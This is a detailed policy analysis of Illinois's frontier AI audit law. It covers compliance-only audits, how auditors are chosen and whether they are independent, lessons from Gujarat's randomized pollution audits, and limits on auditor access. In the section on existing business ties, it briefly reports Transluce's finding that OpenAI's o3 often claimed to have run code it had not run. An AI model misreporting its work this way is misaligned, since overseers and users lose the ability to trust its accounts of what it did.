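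Coverage is probably the easiest to satisfy, because the company only has to describe "how [it] approaches" each subject. Of these subjects, standards comes closest to providing an outside measure, because if a company promises to follow a named standard, the auditor can check it against a text the company did not write. OpenAI, however, describes its approach as "informed by" several standards, including a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is a much weaker promise than following them.

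None of this work establishes whether a model is safe or whether the company chose a sensible threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, divides biological and chemical risks into tiers. A Tier 2 model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model can, among other things, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Two other companies could adopt these tiers but require strong safeguards at different points, one from Tier 2 and the other only from Tier 3. If each released a Tier 2 model, only the first would have to add the safeguards. Both could pass the audit by following their own frameworks, although the unprotected model would be more dangerous.

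The auditor reviews the company once a year, which may be months after it released a model, and the Act does not require the company to prove that a model is safe before the public can use it. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) therefore misdescribed the law when it said that the largest AI companies must first "prove their systems are safe." DLA Piper's subtitle, which refers to audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models," could also give the wrong impression, because the auditor reviews the company.

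The audit comes closest to judging safety when it checks the company's public statements. If a company announces that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor has to consider whether the test results support the claim. But the ban on false statements does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances, so the auditor could conclude that the company had reasonable grounds for its claim without deciding whether the claim was correct. And a company that openly acknowledged a serious danger would not be making a false statement.

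### A specific commitment and a vague one

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains some commitments that would be easy to audit and others that would be hard. Version 3.1, published in April, predates the Act, so we assume for illustration that Google uses the same text in Illinois in 2028.

Google commits to a "critical capability assessment" before it first makes a new frontier model available outside the company. The assessment examines whether the model has reached, or is close to reaching, a level of ability that could pose a severe risk without safeguards. A footnote makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving the model to a small number of trusted testers, if the appropriate governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. An auditor could ask:

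- Which new frontier models did Google make available outside the company during the year, and when?
- On what date did staff complete the assessment of each model, and which risks did it cover?
- If Google released a model without an assessment, who received it?
- Which governance body approved the exception, and did it do so before the release?

An auditor should be able to answer most of these questions from Google's records. If Google released four models and completed all four assessments first, it kept the commitment. If it gave one unassessed model to 40 testers and has a dated approval, it probably still kept the commitment. If it gave the model to 4,000 testers, the auditor would have to decide whether 4,000 is a small number, so even this fairly specific commitment requires some judgment.

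The commitment on protecting model weights is much harder to audit. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels, Google must either give its weights the recommended level of security or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate." Google says it might make that assessment if, for example, the security matches what others apply to similar models, or the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

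An auditor can find out who at Google assessed whether its security was adequate, when they did so and on what grounds. If they relied on a comparison with competitors, the auditor can ask which competitors and how Google knew what security those companies had. The auditor cannot measure whether the security was adequate, because the framework contains no measure of adequacy apart from Google's own assessment. Google could therefore comply with the framework with security well below the recommended level, if the right people had recorded a decision that it was enough.

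*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, considers the framework an improvement, partly because it raised the recommended security for misuse risks. The review also criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. An Illinois audit would add some accountability by establishing that Google made these judgments and had reasons for them, but the Act gives outsiders no authority to replace them.

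OpenAI says in its framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a statement that no conduct could violate. It makes much firmer promises about procedure in the same document, including that it will assess the framework at least every 12 months and publish a log of material changes.

Anthropic's voluntary policy contains a similar mixture of promises. The company promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which anyone with access to the distribution list could verify. But it says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering its safety goals merely because it has failed to meet them. Across these documents, the easiest promises to check tend to concern dates, documents and approvals, while promises about how much risk to accept leave more to the company's judgment.

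*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the companies' published frameworks and found a related weakness. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. The ratings predate the 2026 documents from Google and OpenAI, but those documents still use "acceptable" in important places. Omitting a commitment to look for unknown risks would not necessarily violate the Illinois law either, because the ten subjects do not expressly include it.

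### The assessment of internal controls

The auditor must also provide a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out "such implementation." DLA Piper notes that the Act does not define internal controls, and reads "such implementation" as implementation of the framework. That is the most natural reading, although the phrase refers to nothing earlier in that paragraph of the Act.

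This assessment could reveal problems that a check of past compliance would miss. Suppose a company completed every promised test on the six models it released in a year, but only because one engineer remembered to ask for them. The company complied, but its controls are poor, and it might release the seventh model untested if that engineer leaves. An auditor should be able to report this weakness even if it finds no deviations from the framework.

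The word "empowerment" also lets the auditor examine how much authority the responsible people really have. Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant training and release decisions. An auditor of a similar arrangement could ask whether the officer had ever delayed a release, what happened next, and whether the officer had enough staff to review the evidence. OpenAI's legal framework assigns responsibility for compliance to two companies in its group and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on who governs releases. An auditor would therefore have to look outside that document to assess OpenAI's controls properly.

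Because the term has no definition, an auditor might reasonably include systems connected with duties outside Section 10. For example, senior managers can learn through the anonymous reporting channel in Section 20 that staff are ignoring the framework, so it's hard to assess the controls fully without considering that channel. The auditor would examine how well the channel works as a control but would not have to certify that the company had complied with Section 20.

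Good controls make a company more likely to follow its framework, but they don't make the framework better. If the framework sets a dangerously high threshold, effective controls will make sure that everyone applies it.

### Passing by promising little

Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, helped shape the bill and calls it "a huge step forward." He also told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have an outsider confirm it, and release a model that was "still a risky thing to have out in the world." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights said the audit can serve its purpose only if companies publish concrete frameworks backed by processes that an outsider can verify.

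The Act gives companies a reason to make weaker commitments. Suppose one company promises an outside biological test for every model and completes nine out of ten. A competitor promises only to consider outside tests and completes two out of ten. The more careful company has broken its framework and could face a civil penalty. If the auditor considers the failure material, a public report will also describe it. The competitor may receive a clean report. After a few audits, a company's lawyers could well advise it to replace "will" with "may" in its framework.

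A large developer can legally weaken its framework. If the change is material, the developer has to publish its reasons, but the Act doesn't set a standard for them. The auditor would then presumably check later conduct against the new version. The audit report's recommendations wouldn't necessarily help, because Section 10(d) directs them at improving compliance and doesn't mention strengthening the framework.

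Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a company can change a policy it wrote itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

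The example shows that a company can withdraw a firm promise for reasons it considers responsible. Anthropic explained that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An audit requirement would give companies a legal reason to withdraw such promises, in addition to the competitive one. The example is not evidence that audits make frameworks vaguer, because Edly-Allen did not file the Illinois audit text until May and the policy is outside the compliance framework.

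Several things could limit the effect. New York's law requires more detail, so a company that wants one framework for all three states cannot be as brief as Illinois alone might allow. Having to publish a justification makes it harder for a company to weaken a commitment quietly. An auditor, if willing, could also report that a commitment was too vague to test, which might embarrass the company into writing a better one.

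### The case for starting with compliance

NYU Stern defends the limited scope by arguing that measures of AI safety "remain contested and elusive." The companies' own documents support this argument. Google says its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. If developers cannot write a precise standard for their own models, Illinois would have had difficulty writing one for auditors to apply to all of them.

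Compliance is a more manageable subject, and it matters because even a good safety plan gives the public little protection if the company does not carry it out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. In the Illinois audit, the standard is still what the company itself intended.

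TechNet, which opposed the audit for lack of established standards, objected even to this. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." The objection has some force when a framework contains words like "adequate" and "acceptable," but much less when a company has promised to complete a test before release. The companies also choose the wording, so they can reduce subjectivity by writing commitments an outsider can check.

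Anthropic's voluntary policy provides for separate reviews of compliance and safety. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Anthropic also wants outside experts to review its Risk Reports, including the quality of the reasoning and the overall level of risk. That second review is closer to what Wisor wants, but Anthropic calls it an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it. The policy requires it only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a model capable of largely automating AI research and the public version omits important safety information.

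NYU Stern wants other states to go further by setting standards for what counts as an adequate framework, and Wisor wants outsiders to help judge when models are ready for release. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger rules than Illinois's. Frontier developers would have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and show how they had mitigated them, and a government agency would have the authority to act on the results.

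## Choosing an auditor who is competent and independent

A large developer hires its own auditor. The Agency does not select or approve the auditor or keep a list of acceptable ones, so the auditor's quality depends on a few conditions in Section 10(d) and on how carefully the company applies them.

### The conditions in the Act

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit," which under the enrolled text includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The expertise can belong to people the firm brings in, so an accounting firm whose partners know little about AI could still qualify. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the rule as requiring "demonstrated frontier-model safety expertise," which is stricter than the text.

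The Act does not specify how much of this experience is enough, or require the specialists to work on the audit itself. Suppose a firm paid two former AI researchers for a three-month project in 2026, but neither works there when it takes on an audit in 2028. The firm has experience contracting with experts, but it also needs the competence to perform this audit, and a court could well decide that a team unable to understand the developer's test results lacks it.

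The Act prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would lose money if a bad report lowered their value. If the developer owned part of the auditor, it could influence the auditor's managers.

The company may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results. For example, the company could agree to a flat fee of $2 million or an hourly rate, but not to $1.5 million plus a $500,000 bonus for a clean report. Because the rule covers "any payment," it should also prohibit promising the auditor consulting work next year in return for a favorable report this year, though it doesn't address an auditor who merely hopes for such work.

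When Governor Pritzker signed the bill, his office described the auditors in broader terms than the Act does. It said that auditors "without financial conflicts of interest" would conduct the evaluations, according to StateScoop's *Illinois governor signs AI safety law requiring audits of frontier models*. KOGO's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) has "qualified experts without financial conflicts of interest," apparently as a paraphrase. A firm that hopes to win a $50 million consulting contract from the developer has a financial conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, but it may not have the kind of financial interest in the developer that the Act prohibits.

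### What counts as a financial interest

The Act does not define "financial interest." The term could mean only a stake in the other party, such as shares, options, a loan or a right to part of the profits. It could also be read more broadly to include business relationships that give one party a reason to want the other to prosper.

The wording favors the narrow reading, because people don't usually say a supplier has a financial interest in its customer. But the purpose of the rule favors the broad reading, since a large contract can influence an auditor as much as a small shareholding. The broad reading does need a limit, because every paid auditor wants its fee and the Act expressly allows the fee.

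Even on the narrow reading, it is unclear whether the rule covers a developer's affiliates. It mentions only the developer and the third party, although the drafters included affiliates in the revenue test for large developers. An auditor might own shares in a publicly traded parent company but none in the subsidiary that trains the models. A court would probably treat those shares as an indirect interest in the subsidiary, but the company could cite the omission of affiliates to argue otherwise.

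It is also unclear whether the rule covers the personal investments of the people doing the audit, because the "third party" is normally the firm. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved, which suggests the drafters expected some personal conflicts to remain.

At the other extreme, the rule sets no minimum size for a disqualifying financial interest. An accounting firm's pension fund might hold an index fund with a few thousand dollars of Alphabet shares. Federal rules for auditors of public companies prohibit such indirect interests only if they are material. Illinois makes no such exception, so a very literal reading could disqualify nearly every large firm from auditing Google. The Attorney General is unlikely to take that position, but a careful firm would want to confirm that before accepting the work.

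### Protections the Act does not include

Several safeguards that are common in other kinds of auditing are missing from the Act:

- There is no license, accreditation or state roster. No professional body can expel an AI auditor for bad work, and the civil penalties in Section 25 apply to developers, so the Attorney General cannot use them against the auditor.
- An auditor may sell the developer other services. A consulting firm could design a company's procedures for assessing catastrophic risk one year and audit them the next.
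- The same firm and the same lead auditor may stay indefinitely. At US public companies, the lead partner on the financial audit must step aside after five years.
- There is no waiting period before changing employer. A manager could leave the developer's safety team on Friday and lead its audit on Monday, or an auditor could negotiate a job with the developer while writing the report.

The Act requires "an independent audit," and the word "independent" may itself impose a requirement. The Attorney General could argue that a firm reviewing procedures it designed isn't independent, even if it owns no shares in the developer and receives a flat fee. That argument seems strong in such an extreme case. It is weaker for a firm that has merely had the same client for ten years, because the legislature could have set a time limit and didn't.

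The history of financial auditing shows why the missing restriction on other services matters. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. An auditor in that position can lose more than the audit fee if it displeases its client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services an auditor may sell to a public company it audits.

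The Agency has no general rulemaking power to fill these gaps, but a developer can voluntarily adopt stricter conditions. It could make them binding by writing them into its framework. For example, the framework could say that the developer will change auditors every five years and buy nothing else from its current auditor.

### Whether enough qualified firms exist

Amendment 2 added the Act's conditions for auditors after Senator Curran complained that his next-door neighbor could serve as one. The conditions exclude people with no relevant experience, but someone who runs a two-person consultancy and has employed a former AI safety researcher could arguably qualify.

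According to Schweikert, TechNet still complained after the amendment that there were no national certifications. The amendment added none and left the developer to judge, at least initially, whether a firm was competent.

Representative Didech, the House sponsor, thought the market could supply the auditors. He told reporters that he had discussed the question with House legal staff and that the legislature's AI working group had researched which companies could do the audits. In Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, he described "a developing robust ecosystem of these small boutique firms" alongside large international accounting firms capable of the work. He said this made legislators comfortable keeping the requirement.

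Didech is probably right about the numbers. If only half a dozen developers qualify, Illinois needs about half a dozen audits a year, and two or three capable firms could do them all. It is harder to find a firm that understands frontier models, knows how to audit a company's compliance and is independent of the company.

In the Korea Times opinion article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, James and Chase Malackowski argue that accounting firms know how to check an organization against a set of controls, while AI evaluation groups know the technology but mostly test models. They think the Act requires audits from a profession that doesn't exist yet. Both are founders of an AI assurance company that could profit from the creation of that profession, but their description of what each group lacks is plausible.

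Illinois's position has been compared with earlier cases in which outside inspection became an institution. In 1894, when electricity was setting buildings on fire and manufacturers were saying their electrical products were safe, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test them. It became Underwriters Laboratories. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 led to a profession of financial auditors with rules on independence and methods. If AI auditing develops in the same way, the first few Illinois audits may be the least reliable, because the auditing firms will be learning on the job and no professional body will be reviewing their work.

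### Accounting firms and specialist groups

The "Big Four" firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, are the best-known candidates among accounting firms. AI Directory named them as possible auditors when the bill passed, along with smaller research groups that test AI systems. Each of the four employs well over 200,000 people worldwide, so they have enough staff for the work. Their staff have long experience of selecting records to check, interviewing the people responsible for a procedure, and documenting evidence so that a colleague can review it.

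Much of a Section 10 audit requires these skills. An experienced accountant can establish that a company finished a biological-weapons test on March 3, that the right executive approved the results on March 5, and that the model went on sale on March 10. But the accountant might not notice that staff had given the model only one attempt at each question, although a determined user would make a hundred. An AI specialist would be more likely to recognize that such a test could greatly understate what the model can do, and to ask whether it was the assessment the company had promised in its framework.

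The Malackowskis expect the accounting firms to hire technical staff without much trouble. They think it will be harder to combine their judgment with an auditing method that meets professional standards. In the example above, the firm would have to decide how many attempts were enough, record why, and defend its answer to a client that employs hundreds of specialists.

Specialist groups have the opposite strengths. METR, a California nonprofit, measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks without human help and has tested models for several leading developers. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, including software for searching the long records that AI agents leave of their work. Staff at either group could judge a developer's tests much better than most accountants could. But both groups are small and better known for studying models than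 for certifying that a company has followed its procedures.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is closer to the subject but may be less available to conduct audits. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to promote independent auditing of frontier AI. It works mainly on how such audits should be done and who should require them, so it might contribute more by developing methods than by signing audit reports.

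An accounting firm could lead the audit and hire a specialist group to examine the technical evidence. The competence rule seems to allow for this, since it counts experience "contracting with" experts. But the ban on financial interests applies to the third party that the developer retains, which would be the accounting firm. The ban would not clearly cover a specialist subcontractor that owned shares in the developer, even though the subcontractor's judgment might determine the most important findings.

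### How existing business ties would fare

Some of the most likely auditors already do business with the companies they would audit. In May 2024, PwC announced that it would become the largest customer and first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. If PwC audited OpenAI while it had a similar arrangement, a damaging report could put off customers and reduce PwC's own revenue from selling the product.

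The narrow reading would allow the appointment, because a resale agreement gives PwC no ownership of OpenAI. The broad reading would probably prohibit it. The broad reading makes more sense in this case, since a reseller benefits directly from its supplier's good reputation.

Deloitte has a different kind of tie to Anthropic. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Deloitte would make Anthropic's Claude models available to more than 470,000 of its staff. Most of the money in such a deal goes from the auditor to the developer. If Deloitte paid a hypothetical $200 a year per person, Anthropic would receive about $94 million a year, many times any likely audit fee.

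Deloitte might be more independent because it is a large customer, which Anthropic would have reason not to upset. But Deloitte also planned to train 15,000 professionals to help its clients use Claude, and a firm that earns consulting fees by recommending a product has a reason to avoid publishing doubts about the company that makes it. Neither part of the relationship would disqualify Deloitte on the narrow reading, though on the broad reading each company arguably has a financial interest in the other.

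Specialist groups more often depend on developers for access. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. Free access is valuable, but it is not a stake in the developer, so it would not disqualify METR on the narrow reading. METR could also audit developers without taking payment, because the Act permits a fee but does not require one.

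The Act prohibits financial interests and doesn't mention research. The Malackowskis are therefore mistaken when they write that the research relationships many evaluation groups have with developers are "the one arrangement the statute forbids." The practical concern is still reasonable, because a group whose research depends on early access to new models could fear losing that access if it published a harsh audit.

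A group can still criticize a company that gives it access to its models. Transluce, which had early access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, reported in April 2025 that the model often claimed to have run code when it had not. But a report that the company had broken the law would test the relationship more seriously than this finding about a model's behavior.

The meaning of "financial interest" could therefore determine whether some of the largest firms are eligible. A broad definition would make the auditors more independent but could leave a developer with very few to choose from, particularly if the accounting firms have alliances with several AI companies each. A narrow one would keep the large firms available but allow commercial ties worth much more than the audit. An auditor could reduce the problem by giving up reselling and consulting work for any developer it audits,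 but the Act doesn't clearly require this.

### When the company chooses and pays its own auditor

Even an auditor with no other ties to a developer usually wants to be hired again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains how this can damage a whole market. Companies look for auditors who will report favorably, so auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency. Honest auditors lose business, and so do careful ones, because an auditor that already knows what it will report can save money by doing less work.

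The small number of AI developers could make this incentive stronger. A specialist firm with $5 million in annual revenue would get 40% of it from a single $2 million audit. If it reported serious failures and lost the client, it would have only a handful of other potential clients, all of whom could read the report. Losing a $2 million fee would barely affect a Big Four firm, though the firm might have a much larger consulting or resale business to protect.

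Auditors also have reasons to be strict. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, and the lead auditor signs it. If a developer received a clean report and a journalist later found that the developer had skipped half its promised tests, the auditor's reputation would suffer with all its clients. Some developers may also want a demanding auditor, because a report from a firm known for leniency would do little to reassure customers or governments.

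Most financial auditing depends on similar incentives, and legislators have usually responded to its failures by restricting auditors while still letting companies choose them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of mandatory auditor rotation when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress did not require rotation, but it created a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine those auditors. Illinois also lets AI developers choose their auditors, but it has no such body.

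### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They ran the study in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required yearly environmental audits of its more heavily polluting plants since 1996. The auditor visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's Pollution Control Board. At the time of the study, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

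On paper, Gujarat had stricter rules for auditors than Illinois has now. The regulator certified each audit team and reviewed its certification every two years. The four members of a team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and void their reports on other plants.

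The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

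- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks."
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

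The researchers also measured honesty under the old system by arranging backchecks at some of its plants near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors that this could happen. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (the dust and soot in chimney gases), but the backchecks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors seem to have been inventing numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

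Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system reduced this to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the new system.

The plants also began to pollute less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and now had more reliable evidence.

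The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They expected the parts to depend on one another. Without backchecks, a plant could pay its randomly assigned auditor on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would keep getting work even if someone occasionally checked its readings. A separate, non-randomized analysis suggested that the accuracy payments in the second year improved reporting further.

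Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price for audits and that software now matches them with auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

### How much of this applies to Illinois

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experimental system | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
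| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| How the fee works | Negotiated, often too low to cover the work | Flat and sufficient; based on accuracy in the second year | Negotiated, but cannot depend on the results |
| Independent repeat checks | Little oversight | 20% of readings | None required |
| Who may audit | Teams certified by the regulator | The same | Any firm that meets the Act's conditions |
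| Limit on consecutive years | Three | The same | None |

Illinois has only one feature of the experimental system, and only in part. The auditor's fee for the current audit does not depend on whether the report is favorable, but a developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and hire someone else the following year. In the experiment, a plant could not replace its auditor with a friendlier one.

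Gujarat's old system already had the kinds of safeguards that critics of the Act most often suggest, including certification, technical qualifications and a limit on consecutive years of auditing, yet many auditors still falsified their readings. A state license for AI auditors would help exclude incompetent firms, but it might do little to prevent leniency if developers still chose their auditors from among the license holders.

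Illinois's audits should be harder to falsify than Gujarat's in some respects. Hundreds of small plants in Gujarat bought cheap audits with little public attention, whereas journalists, competitors and researchers will examine the first reports on companies such as OpenAI and Google. An established accounting firm also has more to lose than a small pollution auditor. Gujarat's old system may also have been unusually bad, and a market that starts with more honest auditors has less room to improve. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline for the study and pointed out that some Indian states already used independent, randomly assigned audits for small public works such as school buildings.

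In other respects, leniency could be harder to detect in Illinois. A pollution reading is a number that someone else can measure again ten days later. A second auditor could repeat some AI compliance checks just as easily, such as checking whether a test came before a release. But if the first auditor judged a safeguard "adequate" under a vaguely worded framework, a second might disagree without either being dishonest.

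AI developers may not respond to honest audits as the plants did, either. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the sample, so the owners had reason to worry about an honest report. A large AI developer faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. More truthful audits would still inform the public, but they might not change the developer's behavior as much.

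Illinois would need new legislation to adopt the Gujarat model. The legislature could add the cost of audits to the yearly fee that large developers already pay, and let the Agency choose and pay the auditors. Random assignment would be more difficult. The state would first need a list of qualified firms, and might find that only one or two had no conflicts of interest with a particular developer. Developers would also object to giving a firm they hadn't chosen access to some of their most sensitive information.

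As a compromise, the developer could propose three qualified firms and the Agency could pick one for a fixed three-year term. The developer could still exclude firms it didn't trust with its secrets, but it couldn't dismiss an auditor for a critical report. Backchecks, in which a second firm re-examines a small random sample of the first firm's work, would be simpler to introduce because the first firm wouldn't have to be replaced. With only about half a dozen audits a year, even one backcheck annually would give every auditor a meaningful chance of being checked.

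### A checklist for judging an appointment

The following questions would help a journalist, investor or official judge a developer's choice of auditor. The Act directly addresses only some of them, and the developer does not have to publish all the answers.

- Who on the audit team understands frontier model safety, and did those people examine the technical evidence themselves? The Act requires the firm to have experience hiring such experts but does not guarantee them a major role.
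- Has the firm audited an organization's compliance with written commitments before? Skill at testing models is not enough to show that it can.
- Does the auditor or the developer own any part of the other, directly or through a parent company? A direct stake disqualifies the auditor.
- What else does the auditor sell to, buy from or resell for the developer, and how does that business compare in value with the audit? Include the same ties for any specialist subcontractor.
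- Does the fee look sufficient for the work, and is it independent of the result? The Act prohibits a bonus for a clean report but sets no minimum fee.
- Who inside the company chose the auditor? An independent committee of the board is a better choice than the managers whose work is under review.
- Has anyone leading the audit recently worked for the developer, or agreed to join it?
- How long has the firm had the job, and if it is new, what did its predecessor report? A change of auditor right after a critical report deserves an explanation.

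## Carrying out the audit: access, standards and evidence

Section 10(d) of the Act gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without copying them. The Act's only instruction on method is that the audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Trade groups told the legislature and the governor that no such standards exist for this kind of work.

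### What the auditor may see

The auditor's access to material beyond the unredacted documents depends on what it has to check. To find out whether staff finished a biological-weapons test before a release, it needs the test results, the approval and a record of when the model became available, but not the model's weights or training code. To check who had access to the weights, it needs the log of who opened the files and perhaps a demonstration of the controls, but not a copy of the weights.

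The Act refers to materials and doesn't mention people or computer systems, so the auditor has no express right to interview staff, watch a meeting or run its own tests on a model. The drafters probably didn't intend to rule out interviews, since an auditor would struggle to assess the "empowerment" of senior staff from documents alone. But an uncooperative developer could argue that it only has to provide documents.

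Legal privilege, which lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, could also limit what the auditor sees. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege because audit findings could become evidence in an investigation or lawsuit. For example, a developer's lawyers might write the only memo on whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold. The Act doesn't address whether the auditor may read that memo, and the developer could lose its privilege in later lawsuits by showing it to an outsider. The auditor could instead ask for the test results behind the memo, since privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts.

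### What the security restrictions cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An AI auditor might learn how a developer protects its model weights, and that information would help someone steal them.

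The Act allows restrictions on how the auditor handles information if they protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Confidential business information is not a permitted reason for redacting a published document, so a developer can restrict how the auditor handles some information that it could not redact.

| Restriction | Cost to the audit | How to reduce the cost |
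|---|---|---|
| Review on the developer's premises | The work takes longer, and fewer specialists can take part | Provide a private room and let specialists visit separately |
| Limits on notes | The auditor relies on memory, and colleagues can't check its reasoning | Let the auditor keep full notes in a locked file on the premises |
| No copying | The auditor can't search or compare large sets of records with its own software | Install the auditor's software on a secure computer at the developer's office |
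| No keeping or removing materials | The auditor can't defend its findings later or compare one year with the next | Have the developer store a sealed set of the evidence |
| Confidentiality | The auditor can't consult outside experts or raise a concern with the state | Name the experts in advance and allow disclosure to the Attorney General |

The limits on notes and on keeping materials could do the most damage. The usual professional standards require auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor unconnected to the audit to understand what they did and why. This would be impossible if a developer banned all notes. Since the same subsection requires the audit to be consistent with auditing standards, a court would probably allow restrictions only if they still allowed a proper audit. Section 15 of the Act exempts the auditor's "work papers, notes, or derivative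 documents" from public records requests if the state obtains them, so the drafters evidently expected auditors to create such documents.

A sealed set of evidence is useful only if nobody can change it. The developer could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor could then keep the codes without taking any confidential material, and use them a year later to check that the files were still the same.

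Companies in other industries already share sensitive information in similar ways. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI auditors could work on the developer's premises or on devices that the developer issues and monitors. They also point to "clean teams" in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

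Homewood and colleagues recommend an audit trail that records which files a reviewer opens. The trail helps to catch leaks, but managers who can read it during the audit can see what the auditor suspects and prepare their answers. A developer could avoid this by letting only its security staff see the trail. For technical tests, Brundage and colleagues want environments in which the developer can neither observe nor influence what the auditor does.

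### Who settles a dispute over access

Suppose an auditor asks for the internal messages in which staff discussed whether to release a model. The developer offers the minutes of the final meeting and says nothing more is reasonably necessary.

The Act names nobody to settle this dispute. The Agency has no express power to order disclosure, and the auditor has no express right to sue. The Attorney General could argue that the developer never had the audit that Section 10(d) requires, because it withheld necessary evidence. That violation carries a civil penalty. But a lawsuit could take years, and the auditor needs the messages within weeks.

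The auditor's best protection is therefore its contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend clear steps for escalating a dispute, followed by independent mediation. For example, under the contract a disagreement could go first to an independent committee of the developer's board, which would have five working days to respond, and then to a mediator both sides had approved in advance.

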